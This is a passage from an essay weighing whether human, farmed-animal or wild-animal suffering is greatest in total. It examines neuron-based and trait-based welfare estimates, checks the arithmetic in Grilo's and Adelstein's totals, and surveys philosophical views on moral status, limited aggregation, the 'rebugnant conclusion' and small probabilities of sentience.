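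Counting only hours of disabling pain, a broiler's day is about twice as bad as a songbird's if nine out of ten nestlings starve, and six times as bad if predators kill them quickly. If broilers and songbirds were typical of farmed and wild animals, total suffering would be larger among wild animals when nestlings starve, and among farmed animals when predators kill them.

Neither is typical. Laying hens, cattle and sheep bring the farmed average down, or at least nobody has shown that they are as badly off as broilers. Most wild mammals are bats and rodents, and no one has tallied their hours of pain. Weighing by neurons also lowers the threshold to about two, because cows have far more neurons than bats or mice. If only mammals and birds count, it is fair to conclude that we don't know whether farmed or wild animals suffer more in total.

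Sittler-Adamczewski argues that if wild animals' lives are bad, even a small cut in their numbers would do more good than ending livestock farming. His argument depends on including 10¹³ fish. With them, a 0.25% cut would match all livestock by head count. With only mammals and birds, the cut would have to be 15%, and more if farmed animals are worse off than wild ones.

People can still outrank livestock by trait scores. The farmed figure of 1.5 falls below 1 if the average farmed animal's suffering is less than two-thirds as severe as the average person's. That seems unlikely for broilers but possible for cattle on pasture.

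### Grilo's totals by neurons

Grilo's October 2025 study is the most complete attempt to put all these groups on one scale. He multiplies each population by its welfare range and by a score for how good or bad its members' lives are, where 1 is a fully happy life and 0 a neutral one. He estimates welfare ranges with the power rule for neurons, varying the exponent from 0 to 2.

His ratings run from −8.77 for farmed shrimp to 0.885 for people, with broilers at −2.27. He rates wild mammals and birds at one third. He rates wild fish and all soil animals at −0.25, a guess he describes as very uncertain.

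Later he repeated the calculation using metabolic rate at 25 °C instead of neurons. This table gives the results as multiples of human welfare, with a minus sign where lives are bad on balance. The neuron figures for exponents of 1 and 1.5 follow from his inputs.

| Exponent | Farmed, neurons | Wild vertebrates, neurons | Soil animals, neurons | Farmed, metabolism | Wild vertebrates, metabolism | Soil animals, metabolism |
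|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −376 | −977,000 | −5.2 | −75 | −95,000 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −4 | −72 | −0.34 | +0.05 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | −0.0008 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.37 | +0.03 | −0.0007 |

When animals are weighted by neuron count raised to a low exponent, every group's total exceeds humanity's. As the exponent rises, farmed animals fall below humanity at about 0.6, wild vertebrates at about 1.15 and soil animals at 1.25. With metabolic rate instead of neuron count, these groups fall below humanity at roughly 0.8, 0.8 and 1.04 respectively. An exponent of 0.19, which reproduces the ranges in Fischer's book, makes the total for soil animals 418 million times humanity's.

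The crossings for wild animals are close together because total neurons differ much less between groups than populations do. Wild fish have about 14 times as many neurons as humanity, ants 18 times, termites 14, springtails 27, mites 25 and nematodes 169. Smaller animals are more numerous almost in proportion to their smaller nervous systems. At an exponent of 1, each of these groups therefore adds a roughly similar amount to the total, and it makes little difference which ones are included. A commenter on Grilo's post doubted that an animal with 302 neurons could have any welfare. Grilo replied that soil animals would still dominate if he left out everything with fewer neurons than a shrimp, because ants and termites have more. At an exponent of 1, ants and termites alone come to about nine times human welfare.

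Reflective Disequilibrium (2015) had found something similar a decade earlier. Even when each animal was weighted by its number of neurons, the wild insects affected by farmland had much more total weight than the livestock it feeds.

Grilo's totals are net balances, so they need converting before anyone can use them to rank suffering. The human figure of 0.885 is mostly happiness. By his own numbers, human suffering is the difference between 0.885 and 1, or 0.115, which is nearly eight times smaller than the net figure. Comparing animals' suffering with 0.115 raises the exponent at which the totals cross to about 0.85 for farmed animals and about 1.4 for both wild vertebrates and soil animals. Even this probably understates the animals' share, because a life with a balance of −0.25 contains at least 0.25 of suffering and perhaps much more, offset by some pleasure.

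The difference matters in the metabolic study, where wild vertebrates come out slightly positive at an exponent of 1 because the happiness Grilo assumes for mammals cancels the suffering of fish. That result doesn't mean that wild vertebrates suffer little.

Another problem with using metabolic rate as a stand-in for feeling is that bacteria and trees have metabolic rates too. Grilo included them without a separate discount for the chance that they feel nothing. As a result, soil bacteria and archaea have the largest total welfare at exponents up to 1.06, and trees have the largest from 1.07 upward. Even at an exponent of 1.5, trees get ten times as much welfare as humanity. A method that ranks trees above people is measuring energy use, and giving trees a near-zero probability of sentience would remove that result. The neuron study avoids this problem only because trees have no neurons.

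In October 2025 Grilo thought an exponent of 0.5 gave the best guesses, but he now prefers 1. With his inputs, that change cuts the total for soil animals from 977,000 times human welfare to 72 times, although no new evidence about soil animals emerged in between.

Grilo has also applied the method to charities that save human lives, which affect soil animals mainly by changing how much land people farm. For the top charities of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, he estimates that the effect on soil animals is 0.00001 times as large as the benefit to people at an exponent of 2, about 42 times as large at an exponent of 1, and 11 billion times as large at an exponent of 0. He regards the whole range as reasonable, so in his view the effects on soil animals could be negligible or nearly all that matters.

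### Adelstein's punches and deaths

Adelstein gets to his totals by counting deaths. That is legitimate, because in a steady population the suffering per year can also be written as

suffering per year = deaths per year × suffering per life

His version replaces "per life" with "per death", so it leaves out everything an insect feels before it starts to die.

In the May 2025 essay, Bentham's Bulldog supposes that an insect's death hurts about as much as a punch in the face hurts a person. With hundreds of billions of insects dying every second, he says, this is as bad as punching everyone in the world a hundred times a second. The arithmetic is about right, since a hundred punches each for 8 billion people is 800 billion a second. A month earlier, *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue And What To Do About It* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) had estimated 600 billion deaths a second, which works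 out to 75 punches per person.

The 600 billion comes from multiplying 10¹⁸ insects by at least 20 generations a year and dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year. The assumed population is about twice the upper limit for soil insects in the strict sense, but a tenth of the figure that includes mites and springtails. Twenty generations a year means an average life of 18 days. Many worker ants live for months and many larvae die in under 18 days, so the true turnover could be lower or higher.

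The comparison depends mainly on how intensely an insect is assumed to suffer. Suppose the insects are ants, which have 250,000 neurons and, in Duffy's table, a 30% chance of being sentient. If intensity is proportional to neurons, 600 billion deaths a second add up to as much suffering as all human ill health when each insect spends about half an hour in the worst pain it can feel. With the book's trait-based welfare range of 0.073 for flies, a fortieth of a second is enough. An hour of dying is plausible for an insect that starves or has lost a leg, but not for one that a bird swallows. The insect and human totals are therefore close under the neuron-based estimate, while the insect total is far larger under the trait-based one.

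The April essay's calculation is more careful but has an error in the last step. It assumes that an insect's death is 1/600,000 as bad as a human's, so 600 billion deaths a second are as bad as a million human deaths a second, or about 31 trillion a year. Adelstein says this is like giving everyone an experience as painful as death about once every three weeks. But 31 trillion divided among 8 billion people is nearly 4,000 each per year, or about one every two hours. On his own premises, the result is more than 200 times as bad as he says.

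He calls the fraction of 1/600,000 extremely conservative, but it is close to the ratio of an ant's neurons to a person's (1/344,000), before any discount for the chance that ants feel nothing. People also often take days or weeks to die, while most insects die much faster. Someone who thinks the intensity of suffering is proportional to neuron count could reasonably choose a smaller fraction, though it would have to be 500,000 times smaller for insect deaths to count the same as the two or so human deaths each second.

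### All of human history

Checking Adelstein's claim about "a few weeks" in *Wild animal suffering is the worst thing in the world* requires an estimate of how much human life there has been. In *The scope of human experience*, Fabiano and Clare (2023) start from demographers' estimate that about 117 billion people have been born. They multiply the births in each period by life expectancy at the time and get 3.7 trillion years of life, including the years that people alive now have yet to live. With a much lower life expectancy for prehistory, which they think implausible, the total is 2.5 trillion. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) gives an estimate of 1.65 trillion years.

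The highest figure equals about 460 years of humanity at its present size. If people in the past suffered as much per year as people do now, wild animals need to suffer about 8,000 times as much as humanity for three weeks to match it. This is how long each version of the totals would take:

| Animals that count | Trait scores | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | 65 years | 8,400 years |
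| Fish too | 6 days | 70 years |
| Arthropods too | 11 minutes | 22 years |
| Nematodes too | 6 minutes | 21 years |

If life was twice as hard for most of history, these times double, and with the lowest count of life-years they fall by more than half. Either way, the claim of "a few weeks" still fails under the neuron method and holds under trait scores with fish included. It is cautious for someone who accepts the published welfare ranges, but wrong by a factor of several hundred for someone who weighs animals by neurons. Even weighting by neurons implies that wild animals suffer more in a human lifetime than our species has in 300,000 years.

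The April essay goes further and claims that insects plausibly suffer millions of times more each year than humans have in all of history. Humans have lived 3.7 trillion years in total, so for 10¹⁸ insects to suffer even one million times more, the average insect would have to suffer 3.7 times as much per year as the average person, after allowing for the chance that insects feel nothing. The same essay cites a mean range of 0.148 for bees. If average human severity is 0.12, an insect with that range could suffer only 1.2 times as much as a person, even if it spent its whole life in the worst pain it could feel. The claim needs a much lower human severity, or the full 10¹⁹ soil arthropods and a very harsh view of their lives. Without those assumptions, insects suffer perhaps thousands of times more each year than people have in all of history, which would still be enough to support his conclusion.

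### Which assumptions put which group first

The Center on Long-Term Risk published Tomasik's view that nearly all the happiness and suffering in nature belongs to small animals. Every version of the sum that includes fish gives the same result. Humans come first only if one excludes fish and all smaller animals and weights the rest roughly by neuron count, or assumes that intensity of suffering falls faster than neuron count, or assumes that wild fish and insects spend very little of their lives suffering. Farmed animals come first only if mammals and birds are the only animals counted, trait scores are about right, and a day on a farm is around five times as bad as a day in the wild.

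| Animals that count | How intensity scales | Severity | Largest total to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | Trait scores | Same for all | Wild, farmed, human |
| Mammals and birds | Trait scores | Farmed animals suffer over five times as much per day as wild ones | Farmed, wild, human |
| Mammals and birds | Neurons | Same for all | Human, wild, farmed |
| Mammals and birds | Neurons | Farmed animals suffer over twice as much per day as wild ones | Human, farmed, wild |
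| Fish too | Trait scores | Same for all, or wild fish hundreds of times better off | Wild, farmed, human |
| Fish too | Neurons | Same for all | Wild, human, farmed |
| Fish too | Neurons | Wild fish suffer less than a seventh as much as people, relative to the worst each can feel | Human, wild, farmed |
| Soil animals too | Trait scores | Same for all | Wild, farmed, human |
| Soil animals too | Neurons | Same for all | Wild, human, farmed |
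| Soil animals too | Neurons, with an exponent above about 1.4 | Grilo's ratings | Human, wild, farmed |

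## Whether every pain counts equally and whether pains add up

The totals assume that a unit of suffering counts the same whoever has it, and that enough small amounts add up to a large one. Both assumptions are moral, so counting neurons or hours of pain can't confirm them. Someone who accepts every figure so far could still put human suffering first by rejecting either one.

### Does the same pain matter equally in anyone?

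Everyone in the dispute agrees that a person may be able to suffer more than a fish. They disagree about whether a fish's pain matters as much as a person's when the two pains are equally intense and last equally long. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan uses the term "unitarianism" for the view that it does.

Adelstein holds that view and argues for it by elimination, looking for a counterexample to each reason people might give for thinking human pain is special.

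| What is supposed to make pain matter | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The sufferer is intelligent | The pain of babies and severely mentally disabled people would hardly matter |
| The sufferer is human | We could torture intelligent aliens for a trivial benefit |
| The sufferer's species is intelligent | Pain would hardly matter on a planet of creatures exactly like human babies who never grow up |
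| The sufferer belongs to our social contract | The agony of a hermit would not be bad, nor that of aliens who could never affect us |

Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, he adds that species is an arbitrary grouping to use, since one could as well choose the kingdom or some other branch of the evolutionary tree. He also thinks it strange that the badness of a person's pain should depend on what other members of their group can do, since it might as well depend on their neighbourhood.

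These cases are a strong objection to the view that animal pain doesn't matter at all, but a weaker one to the view that it matters less than human pain. You can find the agony of a permanent baby terrible and still think the same agony a little worse in an adult. The argument by elimination also assumes that a single fact explains why a pain is bad. If it matters both how much a pain hurts and whom it happens to, setting aside whom it happens to weakens the case for preventing the pain but doesn't remove it.

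McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, defends a view of this kind. He imagines beings that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, hopes or fears, so that nothing in their minds connects them to their own past or future. He thinks nothing would be lost if one of them vanished and an exact copy took its place. Its pain would still be bad, but he finds it hard to believe that we have no stronger reason to spare a person the same pain. He suggests that a person's moral status (roughly, the respect their nature calls for) gives us a second reason to do so. If that status doubled the importance of suffering, a person's 90 units of suffering would count as 180 and take priority over 100 units in one of these beings.

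McMahan is much less sure about ordinary animals. His worst physical pain came from kidney stones, which at times left him unable to think about anything else, and he supposes that a dog could have almost the same experience. If a stranger could relieve only him or the dog and tossed a coin to choose, he doubts that he could honestly complain that his higher status should have decided it. He ends up thinking that an animal's suffering matters less than the same suffering in a person, but he finds it hard to believe that it could matter much less.

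Kagan argues that status should play a larger role. The capacities that make an individual matter, such as feeling and acting on preferences, come in degrees, so he expects individuals who have more of them to count for more. He thinks a workable morality would have about half a dozen levels, with people at the top, perhaps apes and dolphins next, fish well down, and insects and spiders at the bottom. He insists that animals still count for far more than we usually admit, and calls our treatment of them a "moral horror".

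Kagan's main argument in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) concerns fairness. Many people think we should give priority to whoever is worse off. Even a contented mouse probably has less well-being than most people, so if mice count equally, we ought to spend a great deal on them, for instance by leaving out expensive cheese. He finds this absurd. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that ten dollars may do far more for a person who needs a malaria net than for a mouse that gets the cheese, so priority for the worse off needn't favour the mouse.

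Critics also accuse Kagan of counting the same capacities twice. Sebo, in *Moral Circle Explosion*, illustrates this with a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse. Peter Singer, a unitarian, would choose the elephant if it can suffer more. Kagan would also give the same amount of suffering more weight in the elephant than in the mouse. To test that extra weight alone, Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who makes you divide a fixed amount of pain between a person and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately. It is hard to see why the person's ability to appreciate fine art should matter here.

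Double counting is a particular risk in a ranking. Trait scores and neuron counts already lower an animal's figure because its mind is simpler. Lowering the figure again for the same reason needs a separate argument, and Kagan's case for hierarchy is plausible mostly where the two reductions are hard to tell apart.

### Taking the human side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended putting people first differently, in a late lecture called "The Human Prejudice". He imagined superior but disgusting visitors from space whose interests clash with ours. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on Speaking of Research, a site that defends animal experiments, quotes the question he thought would remain: "Which side are you on?" On this view, a human being needs no further reason to side with humanity, such as humans scoring higher on some neutral scale, just as a parent needs no reason to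 favour their own child.

Critics reply that racists and sexists could say the same. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against this charge and against the complaint that species membership is arbitrary, both of which the philosopher Julian Savulescu had raised. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* describe Williams as a moderate who let animal suffering count but gave human suffering more weight.

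Even if Williams is right, his view bears more on what people should do than on which suffering is worst. A mother who rescues her own child first doesn't think the other child's drowning is less bad. Similarly, someone could side with humanity and still agree that there is more suffering in the sea than among humans.

### How large the discount would have to be

Human suffering would rank first only if a person's pain counted for more than an equal pain in a wild animal, by at least the multiples in the earlier totals. By trait scores, it would have to count at least 7 times as much if only mammals and birds are included, 30,000 times if fish are included and 23 million times if arthropods are. By neuron counts, humanity already ranks ahead of wild mammals and birds, and a person's pain would have to count at least 7 times as much if fish are included and 21 times if arthropods are.

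McMahan's illustrative factor of two wouldn't change whether people rank ahead of wild animals in any of these cases. But it would put people ahead of farmed mammals and birds, whose total by trait scores is only 1.5 times the human total. Kagan gives no figures for his levels, but he mentions a scale running down to a tenth as an example. A tenfold discount would put people ahead of wild fish by neuron count, though not ahead of fish and arthropods combined. By trait scores, wild fish would still have 3,000 times the human total.

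These arguments don't support discounting animal suffering by a factor of thousands, let alone millions. If human suffering always came first, the number of animals wouldn't matter, but a person's mild headache would then come before the agony of every other creature, which neither Kagan nor Williams believed.

Concern might also grow more slowly than numbers. Suppose it rises with the square root, so that a group a hundred times as large counts ten times as much. There are 125,000 wild fish for each person, so their greater numbers would multiply their weight by only about 350. Fish together would still count about 85 times as much as people by trait scores, but people would count more than 50 times as much as fish by neurons. To put people ahead by trait scores, concern would have to grow so slowly that a group a million times as large counted only about five times as much.

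Such rules awkwardly imply that each fish's pain matters less because other fish are in pain too, and their result changes if each species of fish is counted separately. Bentham's Bulldog would attribute the appeal of such rules to scope neglect, the failure to feel how much bigger one large number is than another. He cites the finding that people will pay as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. A formula that matches this pattern describes people's feelings well, but it doesn't show that each additional bird matters less.

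### Can many small pains outweigh a great one?

Full aggregation is the view that pains add up without limit, so that only the total matters. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known case against it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and electric shocks are causing him extreme pain. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many viewers there are. Under full aggregation, if missing part of the match is a millionth as bad as Jones's ordeal, he should wait if more than a million people are watching.

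Few people follow Ball in concluding from this that numbers never matter. In 2014 Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a middle position now usually called limited aggregation. He observed that many people would save a large enough number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let someone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. On his explanation, a smaller claim counts only if it is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. His test is whether you could reasonably put your own smaller claim ahead of a stranger's larger one. You may save yourself from being permanently bedridden rather than save a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve adds together the claims that pass this test and ignores the rest.

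A threshold view instead draws a fixed line on the scale of pain, with pains such as torture above it. On this view, no number of pains below the line can equal one above it. Tomasik similarly thinks pleasure can never make up for unbearable suffering.

The usual objection to thresholds is a chain of small steps. It begins with one person in agony, who is replaced by a thousand people in very slightly milder pain, then by a million in pain very slightly milder again, and so on until everyone has a mild headache. Each step seems to make things worse. Anyone who denies that the headaches are worse than the agony therefore has to reject some step, and say that no number of people in slightly milder pain is worse than a smaller number in slightly worse pain. A defender can point to a break, such as the moment when pain becomes unbearable, but pain doesn't obviously have a sharp one.

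Limited aggregation lets numbers count between neighbouring steps in the chain, which are close enough in severity, but not between its ends, which are too far apart. As a result, which of two pains is worse can depend on what else is being compared. Enough headaches may outweigh many slightly worse pains when nothing else is at stake, but the headaches no longer count once torture is also being compared.

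Alastair Norcross, who accepts full aggregation, argued in 1997 that most of us already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A lower speed limit would prevent some fatal crashes, but we keep the higher one so that many drivers can arrive a little sooner. One reply is that every driver shares both the risk and the benefit, whereas in T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones suffers painful electric shocks so that other people can watch a football match. Insects are more like those viewers than like the drivers, because they and we are different individuals with competing claims.

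### Is insect pain mild or severe?

The answer now depends on how intense a single insect's pain can be. If pain is proportional to the number of neurons, the worst pain an ant can feel is about three millionths of the worst a person can feel, which would be fainter than an itch too mild to scratch. If the book's figure for black soldier flies is right, and they have about a 29% chance of being sentient, a sentient fly's worst pain is on average about a quarter of ours.

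| View | Insect pain scales with neurons | Insect pain follows trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Ants and termites suffer about ten times as much as people | They suffer over a million times as much |
| Limited aggregation | Insects drop out whenever a person's serious pain is at stake | Insects probably count, and their numbers then settle it |
| Threshold at torture | Insects never reach the line | Insects count only if a quarter of our worst pain is enough to reach it |

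Limited aggregation thus makes far more difference than any discount for status. If we estimate how bad an animal's pain can be from its neuron count, limited aggregation excludes nearly every wild animal, not only insects, because even a chicken's worst pain would be about a four-hundredth as bad as ours. If we use trait scores instead, it excludes almost none, and wild animal suffering still ranks first.

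Bentham's Bulldog has three answers to people who think that mild pains can't add up to a severe one. The first is that insect pain may not be mild. He cites estimates that insects suffer on average 5% to 15% as intensely as people, and says that for a person, a pain 15% as bad as a painful death would plainly be serious. This is a good answer to views like Voorhoeve's, because a pain that bad could reasonably compete with many human pains, but it is a weaker answer to someone who sets the threshold at torture. His comparison of an insect's death to a punch in the face also weakens his case. If an insect's death is no worse than a punch, someone with a threshold view can say that no number of insect deaths is as bad as one person burning to death.

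The second answer is that we know too little to be confident that insect pain is mild. Even with a 1% chance that insects suffer 20% as intensely as people, he writes, they would account for nearly all of the world's extreme suffering in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, since 1% of 10¹⁸ insects is 10¹⁶, or more than a million for each person. But the conclusion holds only if pain 20% as intense as our worst counts as extreme. It also depends on multiplying suffering by its probability, and someone who rejects adding up small pains may also object to adding up small chances of large ones.

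The third is that many philosophers reject limits on aggregation, so if insect suffering is the worst thing in the world on a widely held view, everyone should take it fairly seriously. This is reasonable, but moral uncertainty by itself only supports giving insects some weight, not ranking their suffering as the worst thing in the world.

### The rebugnant conclusion

The chain of small steps also runs in the other direction, from great happiness to faint pleasure. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit used it to derive what he called the repugnant conclusion. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) gives a version with numbers. It compares a million people who each have a million units of pleasure with two million who each have 999,999. Most people prefer the larger population, since it has twice as many people and they are almost as happy. Each further step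 doubles the population and takes one more unit from each person, until an unimaginably large population has one unit each, which is barely worth having. Every step but the last raises the total. If the best population is the one with the most pleasure in total, this final population is better than the original million.

Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" replaces the barely happy people with insects. It holds that if a population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a population of people, and we could create only one of them, we should create the ants, other things being equal. Unlike Parfit's human version, Sebo's doesn't need a population that could never exist. If an ant had only a millionth as much pleasure as a person, today's ants would have between two and a half and six times as much in total as humanity, provided that their lives were good on balance.

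The repugnant conclusion concerns happiness and which lives to create. Ranking by total suffering has a similar implication, that enough ants in faint pain would be worse than all of humanity in agony. Both follow from adding welfare across individuals without limit. Anyone who uses totals to call wild animal suffering the worst thing in the world should therefore be ready to accept the implication about ants or explain how to avoid it. If wild animals' pains are severe, no such explanation is needed, because many severe pains can outweigh fewer severe pains even on views that limit adding across individuals.

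Sebo describes several ways to reject the rebugnant conclusion, and they affect the ranking differently. One is to deny that human and ant well-being are comparable, as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard does. This rules out any ranking between species, including one that puts people first. Another is to deny that the world with the most total pleasure is the best one. For example, a ranking by average suffering would put broilers above songbirds on the rough figures given earlier. A third is to deny that we must always bring about the best outcome. This does not change the ranking, because it only limits what we have to do.

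He prefers to accept the conclusion in theory. With Ord, Ng and many others, he signed a 2021 paper arguing that a theory can be good even if it implies Parfit's version. He argues that self-interest and difficulty with large numbers would make the insect version feel wrong to people even if it were right. He adds that a human population would look just as odd to other beings. Much smaller beings would see us as something like Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from everything that it has a claim to all the resources, while much larger beings would see us as a huge crowd with barely any welfare.

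In practice, he expects we shouldn't put insects first any time soon. We know much better how to give people good lives, most insects die young, and human survival may be necessary for improving any creature's life in the long run. These reasons concern what we can do and don't make the insects' suffering any smaller.

### If this is true, does anything humans do matter?

Henry Howard, who complained that insects would make every other moral effort look trivial, also objected on practical grounds. He wrote that slavery and factory farming had reasonable alternatives, but that the average person can see there is no reasonable alternative to politely ignoring quintillions of insects, worms and mites.

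Pete Rowlett answered that a cause can be small by comparison and still enormously important in itself. That seems right. A doctor who cures one patient barely reduces the world's disease, but the patient is still cured. Another commenter, Toby Crisford, thought Howard's objection deserved more respect. He argued that people are right to refuse some arguments before they can say what is wrong with them. His example was a stranger who threatens to torture countless invisible beings unless someone hands over their wallet. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that a feeling of absurdity is useful when it points to a flaw, such as a reason to suspect the stranger is lying. He was less willing to trust the feeling alone, especially from people who already accept impartial altruism, which most others find absurd.

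Absurdity can't settle the facts about insects, but it can be evidence about a moral principle, because we test moral principles partly by whether we can accept what follows from them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made this distinction the centre of a blog post, *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025). He combined two claims, one ethical and one scientific:

1. We owe a creature concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain.
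2. Insects, or many of them, have at least a millionth of the average person's capacity.

He wrote that with about 10¹⁹ insects, their interests would vastly outweigh ours. That number includes mites and springtails, but the conclusion holds without them. If each animal counts a millionth as much as a human, 10¹⁹ of them outweigh humanity by about 1,250 to one, and the roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ larger soil arthropods alone do so by about 60 to one.

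Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) published the full argument under the same title, in a review of three books, including one by Birch and one by Sebo. They claim only that if principles like these are correct, humanity loses its usual priority. One is tempted to accept this result, and the other would rather change the principles. Both think that Birch and Sebo don't follow their own reasoning to its conclusion. Birch, for example, wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. The reviewers calculate that if insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of our sentience, a panel that represented each species fairly would have about a hundred members representing insects for each one representing people. They write that an ordinary panel would surely refuse to raze London to prevent the vast number of insect and other animal deaths there each year, but that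 a panel with proportional representation might reach very different conclusions.

The reviewers object to Sebo's view on similar grounds. If fish and insects matter collectively far more than people, they write, then advising people to give themselves a little less priority is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. Sebo could reply that mild advice may do more good than advice nobody will follow, and the reviewers concede that it might. They also warn against the convenient view that humans are just mentally sophisticated enough to outrank all other animals, but that no being could ever be sophisticated enough to outrank us. Kagan accepts that superior beings would have a higher status than ours.

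In their most memorable case, a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. Nearly everyone would save the neighbour. Yet even if capacity for suffering is proportional to neuron count and ants have only a 30% chance of being sentient, the expected suffering of ten million ants at their worst possible pain is nearly nine times that of one person at theirs. So the intuition that we should save the neighbour seems to count against adding up ants' interests.

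Choosing to save your neighbour from the trolley instead of ten million ants is weaker evidence that ants' pain counts less than it appears, because the choice is about death as well as pain. Your neighbour would lose decades of life, and her family would grieve. McMahan thinks that moral status matters much more to the wrongness of killing than to the wrongness of causing pain, so someone could save the neighbour without discounting the ants' suffering at all. A fairer test would leave death out. Suppose you could spare either your neighbour or the ten million ants an hour of the worst pain they can feel, with no lasting effects on anyone. Most people would probably still choose the neighbour, but they would first want to know how intense an ant's pain can be.

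## Handling small probabilities of sentience

Nobody knows whether an ant feels anything, let alone how intense its pain can be. The usual way to handle both doubts is to calculate expected suffering, as Adelstein did with his 10% chance that fish feel pain. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, he makes the same move for insects, with a 1% chance that they suffer a fifth as intensely as people do. If insects spend as much of their lives suffering as people do, his figure of 10¹⁸ insects gives:

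- if they do suffer: 10¹⁸ × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹⁷, or 25 million times the human total
- in expectation: 0.01 × 25 million = 250,000 times the human total

The probability would have to fall to one in 25 million before the two totals were equal.

Expected suffering can be very different from the most likely amount. If insects have a 1% chance of being sentient and their expected suffering is 250,000 times humanity's, there is a 1% chance that they suffer 25 million times as much as humanity and a 99% chance that they don't suffer at all. Someone who believes these numbers should say that insect suffering is probably not the worst thing in the world, although its expected amount is by far the largest. The expected and most likely amounts get closer as the probability of sentience rises. With Adelstein's 80% probability that fish are sentient and trait-based welfare ranges, wild fish suffer more in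 total than people both in expectation and in the most likely case.

The same reasoning applies to spending decisions. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* compares two projects of similar cost. One would raise the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 units each to zero, a gain of a million units if shrimp are sentient. The other would raise the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 units each to 50, a certain gain of 40,000. At a 10% probability of sentience, the shrimp project has the higher expected gain, at 100,000 units. The two projects would tie at 4%.

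### Pascal's mugging

Many people suspect a trick in this kind of reasoning. Toby Crisford describes a stranger who demands your wallet, an example of Pascal's mugging, in which a threat is so terrible that even a minute chance of its being true seems to justify paying. In a sharper version, the mugger is a sorcerer who first asks how unlikely his story is. If you say the chance is one in a trillion, he threatens to torture ten trillion beings unless you give him £100. He always threatens ten times as many beings as the odds against him, so the expected number of victims is ten however much you doubt him.

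One difference from Pascal's mugging is that the sorcerer can promise a larger payoff to offset any doubt, whereas ecologists' counts of fish and insects don't depend on how much anyone doubts that the animals are sentient. The more common reply is that the probabilities of sentience aren't tiny. Clatterbuck says that they are closer to 0.1 than to 0.000000001. Grilo compares them with the risk of dying in a car, which he puts at about three in a billion per kilometre. People still wear seat belts on short trips, and few regard this as giving in to a Pascal's mugging. A 1% chance of sentience is as large as the risk of dying from driving 3.7 million kilometres.

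The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks. Estimates of crash risk come from accident statistics, while probabilities of sentience come from a few researchers' judgements. A country that spends money on road safety can be confident of saving somebody because it has millions of drivers, but helping more insects of the same species doesn't make success more likely, since probably either all of them feel something or none do.

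Still, the reply is sound for fish, crabs, bees and ants, because their published probabilities of sentience run from 30% to 80% and people routinely act on chances of that size. Fischer says some people see even concern for insects as a mugging. He takes the worry seriously but doesn't think it "carries the day".

The reply fails for nematodes. Duffy, who produced the published 6.8% estimate of their probability of sentience, now thinks lower numbers are more appropriate. Even 1% would be far higher than the probability that a sorcerer's story is true. But reading one researcher's "probably not" differently could change the estimate by a factor of ten, and the result is then multiplied by 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes. Mites and springtails are an intermediate case. Researchers have tested only their relatives, so there is little evidence that their probability of sentience is near 10%.

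Leaving out nematodes, mites and springtails doesn't change which group ranks first. If severity is set at the human level for every group, wild fish, ants and termites would still have about 16 times the total suffering of humans if intensity is proportional to neuron count, and over a million times if it follows trait scores.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

One response to Pascal's mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero, a rule that the philosopher Bradley Monton defends. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, likes the idea but shows that its simplest form fails. A game with 1,000 equally likely results, from losing $1 to winning $998, is worth about $500 on average. But each result has only a 0.1% chance, so a player who ignores every chance below 1% would see nothing to gain. The rule would ignore insect suffering in the same way if someone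 divided "insects suffer" into a thousand exact intensities and discarded each one. To avoid this, the rule could use the probability that insects suffer at least a certain amount.

The effect on the ranking depends on where the threshold is.

| Ignore probabilities below | What drops out, using Duffy's means except where stated |
|---|---|
| 1% | Nematodes, at Fischer's illustrative 0.5% |
| 10% | Nematodes and silkworms |
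| 50% | Fish, crabs, bees, ants and spiders too |

Ignoring very small probabilities, a rule meant for cases like Pascal's mugging, still leaves wild animal suffering ranked first. Only a threshold near 50% would exclude fish, since Duffy puts the probability that salmon are sentient at 45%, which is not very small. Adelstein's estimate of 80% would keep fish in the ranking even at that threshold.

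A threshold also means that a small change in probability can have a very large effect. Under a 1% threshold, insects with a 1.1% probability of sentience would have an expected total 275,000 times the human one in the example above, but at 0.9% they would have none. Grilo objects that once a probability is rounded to zero, no number of animals can make a difference. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes two reasons for rounding down anyway. One applies to small probabilities that we know, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning, and the other to small probabilities that reflect how little we know. Nematodes fit the second case much better, since their estimated probability of sentience might be a product of guesswork.

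### Disliking risk

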